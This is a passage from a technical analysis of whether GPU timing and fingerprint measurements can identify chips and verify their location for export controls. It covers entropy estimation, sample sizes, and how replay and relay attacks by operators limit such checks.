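The length of a fingerprint sets an upper limit on its min-entropy, but the actual amount can be much lower. The timing maps of the two L40s that Alpay and Başaran compared had a correlation of 0.63, so much of each map came from the common design. An SM that is slow on every L40 lengthens the fingerprint without adding entropy. Similarly, Daugman's system for recognising people by their irises records 2,048 bits for each eye, but neighbouring bits tend to agree, and their entropy is only about 245 bits.

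Memory start-up values come closer to the ideal. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) reports about 0.75 bits of min-entropy for each bit of SRAM, so a program would have to read 171 bits of memory to make a 128-bit key. The figure is below 1 because some memory positions tend to start at the same value on most chips.

Averaging over positions can hide a bit's preference for 0 or 1. Suppose the first bit of a fingerprint is 1 on 90 per cent of chips and the second is 1 on only 10 per cent. Across both positions, half the bits are 1s, the same as for fair coin flips, which have 1 bit of min-entropy each. But someone who guesses 1 for the first position and 0 for the second will be right 90 per cent of the time on each, so each position has only 0.15 bits of min-entropy.

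Wilde, Frisch and Pehl (2020), in *Efficient Bound for Conditional Min-Entropy of Physical Unclonable Functions Beyond IID*, found this effect in a public dataset from real chips, in which each bit records which of two neighbouring circuits runs faster. They calculated 240 bits of min-entropy for a 256-bit fingerprint when they treated all positions alike, but 188 when they treated each position separately. The second figure is 52 bits lower because the layout and wiring made the same circuit faster on most of the chips. A race between the SMs of a GPU could easily have the same weakness, since some SMs are closer to the counter on every chip.

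### The price of tolerance

Each additional value an examiner accepts to allow for noise gives a wrong chip another way to pass. In the earlier example, chip A's record was 20, 24 and 21. With times in whole nanoseconds, a limit of 2 on the total difference accepts 25 lists: the record itself, 6 lists at a distance of 1 and 18 at a distance of 2. Each has a probability of at most 2⁻ᴴ, so the chance of a false match is at most 25 × 2⁻ᴴ. The tolerance therefore reduces the effective min-entropy by up to log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits.

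Raising the limit to 4 would allow 129 lists and reduce the min-entropy by up to 7.0 bits. The loss also grows with the length of the fingerprint, because a longer fingerprint has more places where a difference can occur. On a chip with 132 SMs, a limit of 2 allows 35,113 lists and reduces the min-entropy by up to 15 bits.

A more realistic case is a 128-bit memory fingerprint for which the examiner allows 12 wrong bits. About 2.6 × 10¹⁶ values, or 2 to the power of 54.6, lie within that distance of the record. If the fingerprint has 80 bits of min-entropy, the guarantee falls to about 25 bits. That is enough for a single check at one in a million, but slightly less than the 26.6 bits needed for the search among a million chips. Without any noise, the same fingerprint would have had more than enough bits for every task in the table.

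Iris recognition shows the effect in practice. Daugman predicted that if his system accepted two readings that differed in up to 33 per cent of their bits, it would falsely match one pair of different irises in 3.1 million. Lowering the limit to 30 per cent would reduce the rate to one in 1.1 billion, a difference of about 8.5 bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later compared 1.2 trillion pairs of irises and found rates close to these predictions.

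Subtracting the logarithm of the number of accepted values from the entropy can, however, be far too pessimistic. Fuller, Reyzin and Smith point out in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?* that the result is negative for irises, because an iris record has about 249 bits of entropy but more than 2⁹⁰⁰ strings lie within the usual tolerance. A negative result puts the upper bound on the probability of a false match above 100 per cent, which makes the bound uninformative. Yet in the data they cite, even the closest two records from different eyes differed in 548 bits, while the tolerance was about 205.

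The subtraction fails because it assumes that other people's irises might fill the whole region around a record. Suppose, for example, that half of all chips have the three-bit fingerprint 000 and the other half have 111, so the min-entropy is 1 bit. An examiner who allows one wrong bit accepts four values, and subtracting log₂ 4 leaves −1 bit. But no chip has any of the three additional values, so the tolerance doesn't make a false match more likely.

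Fuller and colleagues therefore define fuzzy min-entropy, which replaces the most common single value with the region of accepted values that contains the most chips. If that region holds one chip in a thousand, the fuzzy min-entropy is about 10 bits. Examiners want this quantity because it limits the chance that any one reading falls close enough to a randomly chosen chip's record to match. Calculating it requires knowing how H200 fingerprints are distributed, including how tightly the most similar ones cluster, and nobody has published that. Until someone does, the subtraction is the safe choice, provided the min-entropy it starts from is right.

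### Fuzzy extractors

An examiner with a trusted server can compare a noisy reading directly with a stored record. A cryptographic program usually needs an exact key, because a key with one wrong bit is as useless as a random one. A fuzzy extractor is a pair of procedures for getting the same key from noisy readings. The first takes a reading at enrolment and produces a key, along with helper data that can be made public. The second takes a later reading and the helper data and produces the same key if the two readings are close enough.

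Dodis and colleagues describe a simple way to correct the errors. Suppose the enrolled fingerprint is 101. The program picks one of two codewords, 000 or 111, at random, say 111. It publishes 010, which has a 1 in each position where the fingerprint and codeword differ. Later the chip gives the noisy reading 100. The program flips the bit in the position marked 1 and gets 110. The nearest codeword is 111, and flipping the same bit in that codeword gives 101, the original fingerprint.

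The published 010 also helps a guesser. The codeword was either 000 or 111, so the fingerprint must be 010 or 101. If all eight fingerprints were equally likely at first, publishing 010 reduces the min-entropy from 3 bits to 1. In general, using a code that encodes k bits in n bits reduces min-entropy by at most n − k bits. Noisier chips need codes that correct more errors, which usually have a larger difference between n and k, so these chips lose more min-entropy.

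Wilde and colleagues calculated this loss for their real chips. They used 255 bits with 187 bits of min-entropy, divided into blocks of 15, and a code that corrects up to three errors in each block. The simple formula subtracts 170 bits and guarantees only 17. An exact calculation for each block gives about 41, less than a quarter of the original min-entropy. The same calculation gives 76 bits if it wrongly assumes that all positions behave alike, and an engineer who relied on that figure would believe the key was about 34 billion times harder to guess than it is.

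A last step evens out the remaining randomness so that the key looks like a series of fair coin tosses. The general method of Dodis and colleagues loses another 158 bits in making the key practically indistinguishable from a random one, so a guaranteed 128-bit key would require 286 bits after error correction. The 256-bit fingerprint in Wilde and colleagues' data is far too short for that.

Fuller and colleagues proved that if the designer knows exactly how the fingerprints are distributed, enough fuzzy min-entropy always makes a fuzzy extractor possible. But they also proved that no single extractor is secure for every distribution with enough fuzzy min-entropy. A designer who has measured a few dozen GPUs would have to guess the distribution, while a smuggler with thousands might know it better. Gao and colleagues point out that, in practice, an attacker can also alter the helper data to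 weaken or expose the key, and that there is no general defence.

In return, the registry no longer has to store fingerprints. Dodis and colleagues suggest that a server keep only the helper data and a scrambled version of the key that nobody can feasibly unscramble. A thief who steals both then learns little about the fingerprint. This suits passwords and door locks, where the person presenting the fingerprint wants to keep the key secret, but an operator who wants to cheat in a location check has a reason to share it. If ordinary software on the GPU can calculate the key, the operator can copy it into a decoy, and the fingerprint then identifies the chip no better than an ordinary secret number that works in any machine. Tee and Happel's method doesn't use a fuzzy extractor, since their server compares the readings itself.

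### Answers that the cheat already has

All these limits assume that the cheat has to guess the fingerprint. Someone who steals an enrolment database that contains the fingerprints themselves doesn't have to guess. Given a copy of a fingerprint, its conditional min-entropy is zero, even if the fingerprint had 500 bits of min-entropy when the chip left the factory. A decoy with the stolen record would pass every time, and a stricter tolerance wouldn't help, because the copy contains no noise.

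An operator who replays a recorded answer gets the same advantage without a theft, unless each check uses a new seed, as in Tee and Happel's scheme. With new seeds, the relevant quantity is the min-entropy of the next answer for someone who has all the chip's earlier answers and other chips' answers to the same seed. This min-entropy could be far lower than that of a single answer. If a chip's answers all follow from the same few dozen physical differences, a cheat who has worked those out from old answers could calculate new ones.

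There must also be too many possible seeds to try in advance. A 20-bit seed has about a million possible values, so at 2.9 seconds each, an operator could record a chip's answer to every one in 35 days. Recording the answers to every 32-bit seed would take nearly 400 years.

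## Estimating min-entropy from a small sample of chips

The limits on false matches depend on the min-entropy, which nobody knows for any GPU fingerprint. An examiner has to estimate it from a sample of chips, and a modest error in bits becomes a large error in the false-match rate. Suppose an examiner believes that a fingerprint has 30 bits of min-entropy when it really has 20. For a search among 450,000 chips, the examiner would calculate a limit of one false match in about 2,400 searches, when the true limit is more than two in every five searches.

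### Twenty-four chips with no two alike

The simplest estimate of min-entropy uses the share of the sample that has the most common fingerprint. In a sample of 24 H200s, the size of Tee and Happel's, that share is 1/24 if every chip has a different fingerprint once the examiner has removed the noise, so the estimate is 4.6 bits. It would very probably be the same whether the true min-entropy was 15 bits or 500, because any sample of n chips with n different fingerprints gives log₂ n.

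A more cautious formula comes from SP 800-90B, a standard for random number generators that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2018. It replaces the observed share p with an upper limit, p + 2.576 × √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)), before taking the logarithm. The 2.576 comes from a 99 per cent confidence interval, and *SP 800-90B Refinements* explains that most of the standard's estimators use one end of such an interval. In a corrected worked example from NIST, the most common value makes up 40 per cent of a sample of about 20. The upper limit is 68.2 per cent, which lowers the estimate from 1.32 bits to 0.55. For the 24 chips, the upper limit is 14.9 per cent and the estimate is about 2.7 bits.

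Even 2.7 bits is too high. The formula relies on an approximation that gives far too narrow a range when the sample is small and the share is close to zero, according to *On the Confidence in Bit-Alias Measurement of Physical Unclonable Functions* (Wilde and Pehl, 2020). An exact calculation shows that if 27 per cent of all H200s had the same fingerprint, a random sample of 24 would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including at most one chip with that fingerprint. At the confidence level the NIST formula aims for, the sample therefore supports only 1.9 bits.

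Counting pairs looks more promising, because 24 chips make 276 pairs. If each pair were an independent trial, 276 trials without a match would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one pair in 92 matches. The collision entropy would then be at least 6.5 bits, and the min-entropy, which is at least half the collision entropy, would be at least 3.3 bits.

But the pairs are not independent, since each chip appears in 23 of them. Suppose 18 per cent of chips share one fingerprint and every other chip is unique, so the min-entropy is only 2.5 bits. Two random chips then match 3.2 per cent of the time, about three times the supposed limit. Yet 24 random chips would all differ in about one sample out of 19, so the test can't rule this case out with 95 per cent confidence.

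H200 fingerprints may well have far more than 2.5 bits. Twenty-four chips are simply too few to show it.

### How large the sample would have to be

The table shows what a larger sample would support with 95 per cent confidence if it contained no matching chips. The third column assumes that pairs are independent, which is reasonable if no fingerprint is much more common than the rest. The last column requires no assumption about how common each fingerprint is.

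| Chips tested | Pairs | Collision entropy, independent pairs (bits) | Min-entropy, no assumption (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 276 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10.7 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| 2,450 | 3.0 million | 19.9 | 9.0 |
| 17 million | 145 trillion | 45.5 | 21.8 |

Doubling the sample adds two bits to the third column but only one to the last. Testing about 2,450 chips without finding a match would support a pair-match rate of one in a million. To show that a million chips have a 99 per cent chance of all being different, an examiner needs 45.5 bits and would have to test 17 million chips, 17 times as many as the registry would hold.

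### Adding up the parts

The usual solution is to model the fingerprint as a set of parts, estimate the entropy of each part and add the results. Suppose a fingerprint has 20 parts, each with four equally common values. Each part has 2 bits of entropy, so if the parts are independent, the whole fingerprint has 40. In a sample of 24 chips, a complete fingerprint is unlikely to occur twice, but each value of each part should occur about six times, so the examiner can at least check whether the four values are roughly equally common.

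Measuring even a single part well takes many chips. Wilde and Pehl consider PUFs whose parts are single bits, and ask how many devices a researcher must test to learn how often a given bit is 1. Estimating this frequency to within five percentage points with 99 per cent confidence takes between 658 and 680 devices, depending on the formula. With only 20 devices, a bit that is 1 on half of them could be 1 on 25 to 75 per cent of all devices. At 75 per cent, the bit would have only 0.42 bits of min-entropy, compared with 1 bit at 50 per cent.

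Wilde and Pehl reviewed almost 200 publications on PUFs from 2002 to 2018. Apart from a few large studies, these generally covered fewer than 20 devices, and even the largest measured each bit's bias only to within about ten percentage points. *PUF for the Commons* gives an error of about 10 per cent for an estimate of the min-entropy of SRAM start-up values from 100 devices.

Symmetry in a model can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Entropy Estimation of Physically Unclonable Functions via Chow Parameters* (2019) uses it for a type of PUF whose behaviour depends on n random weights. Its experiments suggest that there are 2n most likely PUFs, all equally probable, so one can count them as a group. With n = 8, the group has 16 members. If the group makes up 1 per cent of a sample, each member has a probability of about 1 in 1,600, which gives a min-entropy of about 10.6 bits, even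 if no single member has occurred often enough to count reliably. The estimate depends on the symmetry holding, which nobody has established for the SMs of a GPU.

### Why the sum is usually too high

Adding entropies is correct only when the parts are independent, and neighbouring parts of a chip often are not. Suppose each of an H200's 132 SMs is fast on half of all chips and slow on the rest. Each SM has 1 bit of min-entropy, so the sum is 132 bits. Now suppose the two SMs in each neighbouring pair agree on 90 per cent of chips. Both are then fast on 45 per cent of chips and both slow on another 45 per cent. These are the most likely outcomes, so each pair has 1.15 bits rather than 2, and 66 independent pairs have a total of 76 bits.

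A researcher who checked the SMs one at a time would miss this, because every SM would be fast on exactly half of the chips. Wilde and Pehl warn that the standard PUF tests fail to detect such correlations. They recommend testing for correlation directly, or examining the distances between all pairs of devices, especially the smallest and largest.

An estimate can also be wrong because chips from the same wafer share features. Suppose a fingerprint has 30 bits of entropy, 10 of which come from features shared by every chip on a wafer. Two chips from the same wafer then have only 20 bits to distinguish them, so they are about a thousand times as likely to match as two chips from different wafers. A sample with one chip from each wafer would contain no such pair, while a sample from a single wafer would provide no information about how wafers differ.

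Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, used four H100s in widely separated regions to make it less likely that they came from one batch. This suited their aim of finding behaviour common to all H100s. A 2014 study of phone loudspeakers used 50 with consecutive serial numbers. An entropy estimate needs both chips from different batches and chips made together, along with records of which wafer each chip came from.

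The common design is a third source of false entropy because it makes many of the same SMs slow on every L40. The timing maps of Alpay and Başaran's two L40s have a correlation of 0.63, so one map predicts about 40 per cent of the variation in the other. Read times on the first L40 they timed ranged over 117 clock cycles. Treating each of the 142 SMs as free to take any of 117 values would give nearly 1,000 bits, but that counts the shared variation as entropy. The estimate should depend on how much the same SM varies from chip to chip, and two chips provide only one difference per SM.

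### Counting the disabled blocks

The pattern of disabled SMs is the only part of a GPU fingerprint whose maximum entropy anyone can calculate without measuring a chip. The version of the H100 for large servers uses 66 of the design's 72 pairs of SMs (NVIDIA, 2022), and the H200 has the same counts. There are 156,238,908 ways to choose the 6 disabled pairs, so the pattern has at most 27.2 bits of min-entropy.

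That maximum would be just enough to search among a million chips with a 1 per cent chance of a false match, which takes 26.6 bits. It would be far too little to make all million chips different, since about 3,200 pairs would have the same layout.

The min-entropy of the layout would be 27.2 bits only if all possible layouts were equally common, and they clearly are not. In the most common group that Fan and colleagues found, two of the eight clusters are complete and the other six each lack one pair. This group contains only 9.5 per cent of the possible layouts, but 23 of their 28 H200s were in it. If all layouts were equally common, only two or three would have been in it. If the observed proportion holds for all H200s, the min-entropy is at most 24.1 bits, even if all layouts within the group are equally common.

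It could be much lower, because chance may decide only a few of the missing pairs. Kuruppu and colleagues explain that a maker first disables the faulty blocks, then disables working ones if needed to fit a fixed profile. They estimate that a chip of 700 to 800 square millimetres has about one defect on average, assuming 0.15 defects per square centimetre. An H200 is missing six pairs, so on a typical chip most of those pairs probably worked.

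The layout's min-entropy therefore depends heavily on how Nvidia chooses which working pairs to disable. Suppose it always disabled the same six on a chip without defects. If defects fell at random, about 35 per cent of chips would have none, and all of them would have the same layout, for a min-entropy of 1.5 bits. If defects clustered, even more chips would have none. If Nvidia instead disabled the slowest or leakiest pairs, the layout would vary much more from chip to chip. Its rule is not public, so the min-entropy could be anywhere from a bit or two to about 24.

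A program may also fail to detect the layout at all. Nvidia groups the working pairs into virtual clusters for software, and one of its patents describes using the same grouping for every chip of a product. On the H100, Kuruppu and colleagues found 12 virtual clusters, with 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 pairs. A fingerprint based only on these sizes would contain no information about the individual chip. The program has to measure something physical, such as timing, to detect the layout.

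### What published studies have counted

*FP-Rowhammer* (Venugopalan, Lowe-Power and colleagues, 2023) probably has the widest gap between calculated and measured entropy. Its method fingerprints DRAM by the bits that flip under repeated reading. A row has 65,536 cells, and there are about 2⁷³ ways to choose five of them, so five flips could in theory provide about 73 bits of information. Labelling every row in a trillion memory modules would take only 60 bits.

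The team then tested 3,611 two-megabyte chunks of memory on 36 identical modules. Bits flipped in 3,603 of the chunks, and no two chunks had the same set of flipped bits. The measured entropy was 12 bits, the maximum measurable with that many chunks. The team extrapolated from the average of 711 flips per chunk to an entropy of more than 7,700 bits.

The extrapolation treats every flip as an independent choice among all the cells. A more basic weakness of the measurement is that noise alone can make two sets of flips differ. When the team hammered one chunk twice, the two sets had no bits in common, so different sets from two chunks do not prove that the chunks differ physically.

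Venugopalan and colleagues recognised the problem, so for the actual fingerprint they hammered each chunk several times and compared how often each bit flipped. In a test of 98 modules, this produced no false matches and recognised the right module 97 per cent of the time. The modules came from six groups of identical products, with 1,332 pairs within the groups. If the pairs are treated as independent, finding no false matches supports a false-match rate below about 1 in 440, or roughly 9 bits. The fingerprint may contain far more entropy, but the sample is too small to show it.

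Error rates can also produce inflated estimates. *Acoustic Fingerprinting Revisited* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of 50 loudspeakers with consecutive serial numbers. A phone played high-pitched tones through each speaker and recorded how loudly the speaker reproduced each tone. The team found no errors in 3,000 recordings, so they fitted smooth curves to the distances between recordings and used the ends of the curves, where they had no data, to calculate an error rate of 0.0155 per cent. They took minus the base-2 logarithm of this rate and got 12.6 bits.

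They then assumed that errors in repeated recordings are independent. Under that assumption, two recordings gave 26 bits and three gave 39.6, which they say is enough to identify billions of phones. But repetition removes only the noise, so two speakers that sound nearly identical will probably match every time.

The step from an error rate to bits is also doubtful. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a system with an error rate of 1 in 6,450 can distinguish about 6,450 phones, because it should make less than one error. That counts only one comparison per phone, but 6,450 phones form about 20.8 million pairs. Their fitted curves imply a false-match rate of about 1 in 30,000, so roughly 700 of those pairs would falsely match. The 50 speakers form 1,225 pairs, which support a little under 9 bits, about the same as the memory modules.

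A more careful approach is to reduce the count before using it. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* that a 10-bit PUF on an FPGA might provide only about 8 bits because of biased bits, correlations between neighbours and unstable positions. That leaves about 256 identities instead of 1,024. The 8-bit figure is an illustration, so a designer would still have to measure how much to subtract for a particular chip.

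### Why randomness tests do not answer the question

NIST's ready-made tests in SP 800-90B, *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sonmez Turan, Barker and colleagues), are meant for the parts of a random number generator that produce unpredictable bits, not for chip fingerprints. The estimators run on raw noise bits collected from such a source (Hall 2021, *SP 800-90B Entropy Source Validation Workshop*), and they depend on statistical assumptions. They estimate how well someone who has seen earlier outputs could guess the next one.

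To evaluate a chip's fingerprint, we need to know how well someone who has seen other chips could guess it. An entropy test on a single chip doesn't measure this. If a manufacturer stored the same million random-looking bits in every chip, the test would give nearly 1 bit of entropy per stored bit, although all the chips would be identical. A chip whose readings were pure noise would also score well, although nobody could recognise it the next day.

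Joining the fingerprints of many chips into one long stream does not make the sample larger, because 24 chips are still 24 samples no matter how many readings each provides.

*FastZIP* (Fomichev, Hesse and colleagues, 2021) used the tests on data that suit them better. Its system lets devices in the same car agree on a secret key by recording the car's movements and converting them into bits. Although the bits had equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the NIST tests gave only 0.43 bits of min-entropy per bit for vertical acceleration, 0.19 for horizontal acceleration, and less than 0.05 for turns and changes in altitude. These estimates were low mainly because consecutive bits depended on each other. Dependence between neighbouring SMs likewise makes a sum over them too high.

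Fomichev and colleagues warn that the tests need more than a million samples for a fair assessment, which they did not have, and tend to underestimate entropy. They still used the low estimates to conclude that devices would have to collect data for 2.5 to 3 times as long before the key was secure. A GPU researcher can't get a million independent samples by collecting data for longer, because each sample would have to come from a different chip.

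### Checking the registry itself

A manufacturer that enrols every chip needs an estimate less, because it can look for duplicates directly. If one comparison takes a microsecond, a single processor core can compare all 101 billion pairs in a registry of 450,000 chips in about 28 hours. The manufacturer could then take the chips with the most similar fingerprints and measure them again with more seeds, or mark them as chips that should not be identified by fingerprint alone.

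The check would also produce the best evidence about the fingerprint. If no two of the 450,000 chips matched, the pair calculation would support 35 bits of collision entropy. But the check comes too late to help anyone decide whether to build the registry, and it does not cover chips sold before enrolment began.

### A study that would settle the figure

A study of about 3,000 H200s could replace most of these guesses with measurements. Nvidia or its manufacturer would have to take part, since only they can say which wafer each chip came from. About 1,000 of the chips should be all the usable ones from 20 wafers, and the other 2,000 should come from as many different wafers as possible. If each of the 20 wafers supplied 50 chips, there would be 24,500 pairs in which both chips came from the same wafer. If none of those pairs matched, that would show that fewer than about 1 in 8,000 same-wafer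 pairs match.

The measurements would cost little compared with the chips. Tee and Happel's program takes 58 seconds to do ten runs with each of two seeds, so one round on 3,000 chips would take about 48 hours of GPU time. The researchers should repeat the round after a restart, in a different server and at a different temperature. They should also map each chip's SMs with Fan and colleagues' method.

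The researchers would use 500 of the chips, all from different wafers, to choose the matching threshold and fit a model that adds up the entropy of the parts. They would fix both before looking at the other 2,500 chips, which form 3.1 million pairs. The model would then have to predict how many of those pairs are closer than any given distance. If it predicts three pairs below a certain distance and the researchers find 300, the parts must be correlated in a way that the model doesn't account for, and its total is too high. If the prediction holds even for the closest pairs, the total is much more believable, although going from the 20 bits that the pairs can test to the 45 that a large registry needs would still be an extrapolation.

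A second team should try to beat the model at predicting readings. The team would get all the data from the 500 chips and half of the readings from each of the other chips, then predict the remaining half. Any success would lower the min-entropy estimate, but failure would prove little, because a smuggler might have better methods or more chips.

The published results should include the distances between the closest pairs. Even three matching pairs among the 3.1 million would mean a match rate of about one in a million. At that rate, a registry of 450,000 chips would contain nearly 100,000 chance matches.

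## Tying a fingerprint to a location

A fingerprint can identify a chip but not show where it is. A given H200 should give the same readings in Singapore as in Shenzhen. To check a location, the examiner has to time the reply and be sure that it came from the right chip.

### What a quick reply proves

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of a round trip allows a distance of at most 100 km. If the server receives a reply 5 milliseconds after sending its message, the chip is within 500 km, even if it needed no time to prepare the reply. If the chip needed at least 2 milliseconds to prepare it, at most 3 were left for travel, and the limit falls to 300 km.

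In general, the limit in kilometres is 100 × (T − C), where T is the total time and C is the shortest time in which the chip could have prepared its reply, both in milliseconds. C is the shortest preparation time rather than the usual one because a cheat will use the fastest method available.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, which is faster than signals travel through fibre. As Brass and Aarne's IAPS paper explains, an examiner can instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. Each millisecond of round-trip time then allows a distance of up to 150 km. But real connections are so much slower that the test could no longer confirm the locations of many chips that are where their owners say they are. After some trials with real ping times, Brass and Aarne expected this to happen perhaps more than half the time.

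An operator can delay a reply for any length of time but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A quick reply therefore proves that whatever sent it is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show where the sender is. For example, Brass and Aarne give an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

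Some location methods nevertheless estimate distance from delay, so an operator can mislead them by slowing the replies. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study in which Gill and colleagues used added delays to move a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. A fixed time limit prevents this. If a server is 400 km from the nearest forbidden territory, a reply within 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is outside that territory. A reply after 9 milliseconds is inconclusive, since either smuggling or a congested router could have caused the delay. According to AI Frontiers, slowing the replies would also make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, which could prompt an investigation.

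A cheat can also get closer to the limit than ordinary internet traffic does by renting dark fibre, unused cable that carries no one else's data. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line covering the roughly 100 km between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Replies to location checks are small, so one line could serve many chips. An examiner therefore can't rely on internet congestion to expose a chip responding from abroad.

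Timing checks of this kind are already in development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a rudimentary prototype for H100s and says that Nvidia is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The paper also points out that a chip can respond only once it is installed and connected to a network, so these checks can't detect a diversion during shipping or storage until the chip fails to come online when expected.

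### Locating three rented GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, by Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay, reports such measurements on rented machines. Its scheme also records timing maps of GPUs. Their best result was for a B200. That machine did not respond to ordinary pings, so they had probes around the world contact an open network port on it. The probes are measuring devices in RIPE Atlas, a public network that publishes their positions.

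The B200's host replied to 169 probes. One probe recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was much too short for its registered position, so that position was probably wrong. Alpay and Alpay looked for the location that fitted the most probes and discarded the one probe that didn't fit. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre where it was supposed to be, and ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 km from that probe, or about 119 km if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The 44 km may therefore be the distance between the best estimate and the claimed site, rather than a limit on how far away the machine could have been.

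For a V100, 167 probes gave a result within 270 km and again ruled out 11 false locations. The nearest reliable probe was further away this time and allowed a distance of 298 km.

A third run, on a machine in Sofia, was much weaker. This time the rented machine itself measured the round trips, to 48 reference points, 30 of which answered. The tightest limit was 3,168 km. Alpay and Alpay report that this ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, but their list contains only ten false locations and Sofia itself, so the correct figure is 9 of 10. The nine included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, which are easy to exclude. The run could not rule out Reykjavik, so a measurement this imprecise would be of little use near the border of a forbidden country.

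The B200 result shows that timing can be precise enough for export control when probes are nearby, but an inspector would need trustworthy probes. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the reference servers could shift the apparent location by about 700 km. An attacker could also support a false location by adding probes with false positions to a public network.

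These measurements also located only the machine that answered, and a server's operating system normally answers a connection to an open port without involving the GPU. The timing would therefore have been the same if the B200 had been somewhere else, although there is no reason to think it was.

### Replay and relay

An operator can have a decoy machine answer for the chip in two ways. In a replay, the operator records a genuine answer from the chip and has the decoy send a copy later, which works even if the chip has since been destroyed. In a relay, the decoy forwards each message to the real chip, wherever it is, and returns the chip's fresh answer. A relay needs the chip to be running and connected, and the forwarding takes extra time.

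Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that network timing alone can't rule out a relay. They argue that the timing map "closes that gap", because a stand-in would have a different map from the enrolled chip. This would be true if the examiner could be sure that the map came from the machine that answered the probes. But the examiner receives the map as a list of numbers. For the RTX 5090, the list has 5,440 numbers, one for each of 32 measuring points on 170 SMs. Because these numbers barely change from hour to hour, an operator could record them once, ship the chip away and have a stand-in return them with a little noise added.

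The certificate contains hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. They show that nobody has altered the map since the certificate was made, but a copied map would produce an equally valid certificate. Asking for a random part of the map each time would not help, because an operator with the whole map could supply any part.

The operator could also use a relay, in which the real chip measures its map in China and sends it to a decoy in the permitted country that answers the probes promptly. Alpay and Alpay did not time the map measurement, and timing it would probably not have helped. A full snapshot of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, while a signal could travel through 20,000 km of fibre, about half the Earth's circumference, and back in 0.2 seconds. The map therefore doesn't prevent a dishonest operator from using a relay. Alpay and Alpay describe the certificate as a check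 for cooperative hosts, where it could still reveal that a cloud company has mistakenly assigned a customer a different type of GPU.

Tee and Happel's secret, single-use seeds prevent replays, because a reply recorded earlier was for a different seed. For each check, a trusted server sends the chip an unused seed and starts a timer. The chip runs the race that the seed defines and returns the result. The server accepts the result only if it is close enough to the enrolled result and arrives within the time limit.

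A new seed does not stop a relay, however, because the decoy can forward the seed to the real chip and send back its correct answer. The verifier can detect the relay only by measuring how long the answer takes.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its design for a chip with a built-in 5G radio. The design uses numbered and sealed messages to prevent replays, and a time limit to deal with relays. The paper classifies Tee and Happel's fingerprint as evidence of a chip's identity, not its location. This leaves out the timed half of their protocol, but that half can prove very little with the present fingerprint function.

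### Three seconds of cover

The function takes about 2.9 seconds to run, much longer than a signal takes to travel. A 1 per cent uncertainty in the run time would be 29 milliseconds, enough for a relay over 2,900 km of fibre.

Suppose an honest chip is 100 km from the server, so the signals take 1 millisecond. The chip usually takes between 2,885 and 2,914 milliseconds to run the function, depending on its temperature and clock speed, so the server must allow 2,915 milliseconds or it will reject some honest replies. A smuggler could move the chip abroad and keep it cool so that it always finishes in 2,885 milliseconds. That leaves 30 milliseconds for the signals, so the chip can be up to 3,000 km away, which is more than the straight-line distance between Singapore and Hong Kong (about 2,600 km).

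The table shows how far away a chip could be for different run times, in addition to the distance that the server already allows.

| Function | Run time (ms) | Uncertainty (%) | Slack (ms) | Extra distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run on an H200 | 2,900 | 1 | 29 | 2,900 |
| One run, steadier timing | 2,900 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 290 |
| Two runs, one after the other | 5,800 | 1 | 58 | 5,800 |
| A function 29 times as short | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

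Two runs matter because Tee and Happel needed two readings to identify every chip correctly. To keep the extra distance below 100 km with a single run, the server would need the run time to within 1 part in 2,900. Tee and Happel give the run time only as "about 2.9 seconds" and don't report how much it varies, so the 1 per cent variation is an assumption. It is plausible because a chip that lowers its clock frequency from 1,980 to 1,960 megahertz takes about 1 per cent longer to do the same work.

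Random variation is the easier part of the problem. An honest chip sometimes replies almost as fast as it can, so the server can repeat the check and look at the pattern of replies. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated this for their 5G design, with a time limit that let through 99.9 per cent of honest replies. The limit was 2.6 milliseconds longer than the fastest honest reply, enough to hide a relay of about 260 km in a single check. But even a 100 km relay made replies miss the limit more often than an honest chip's would. When the server flagged any chip with at least 9 misses in its last 1,000 checks, it caught all 20 relayed chips in the simulation, typically after 374 checks, and flagged none of the 20 honest ones.

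Doing the same with fingerprints would require a lot of enrolment, because each check uses up a seed. At about 23 seconds per seed, enrolling enough for 374 checks would take 2.4 hours. The simulation also had one chip per radio cell and no other traffic, and the signal never passed through the server's software or network card. Replies from an ordinary GPU pass through both, and each stage adds variation. With the standard type of 5G service, the gap in the same simulation was 39 milliseconds, and the server almost never detected a relay of up to 1,000 km. A 2.9-second function with 1 per cent uncertainty would add a gap of similar size before the reply reached the network.

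Repetition doesn't help against a deliberate speed-up. Tee and Happel warn that a cheat might find a faster way to run the function or overclock the chip (run it above its normal clock frequency). If either method saved 7 per cent of the run time, the chip would gain about 200 milliseconds at every check, in principle enough to answer from the other side of the world. The speed-up would also have to keep the race result close to the enrolled one, and nobody has published a test of this. An examiner could base the time limit on the fastest achievable speed, but would then reject chips that honest operators run at normal speed.

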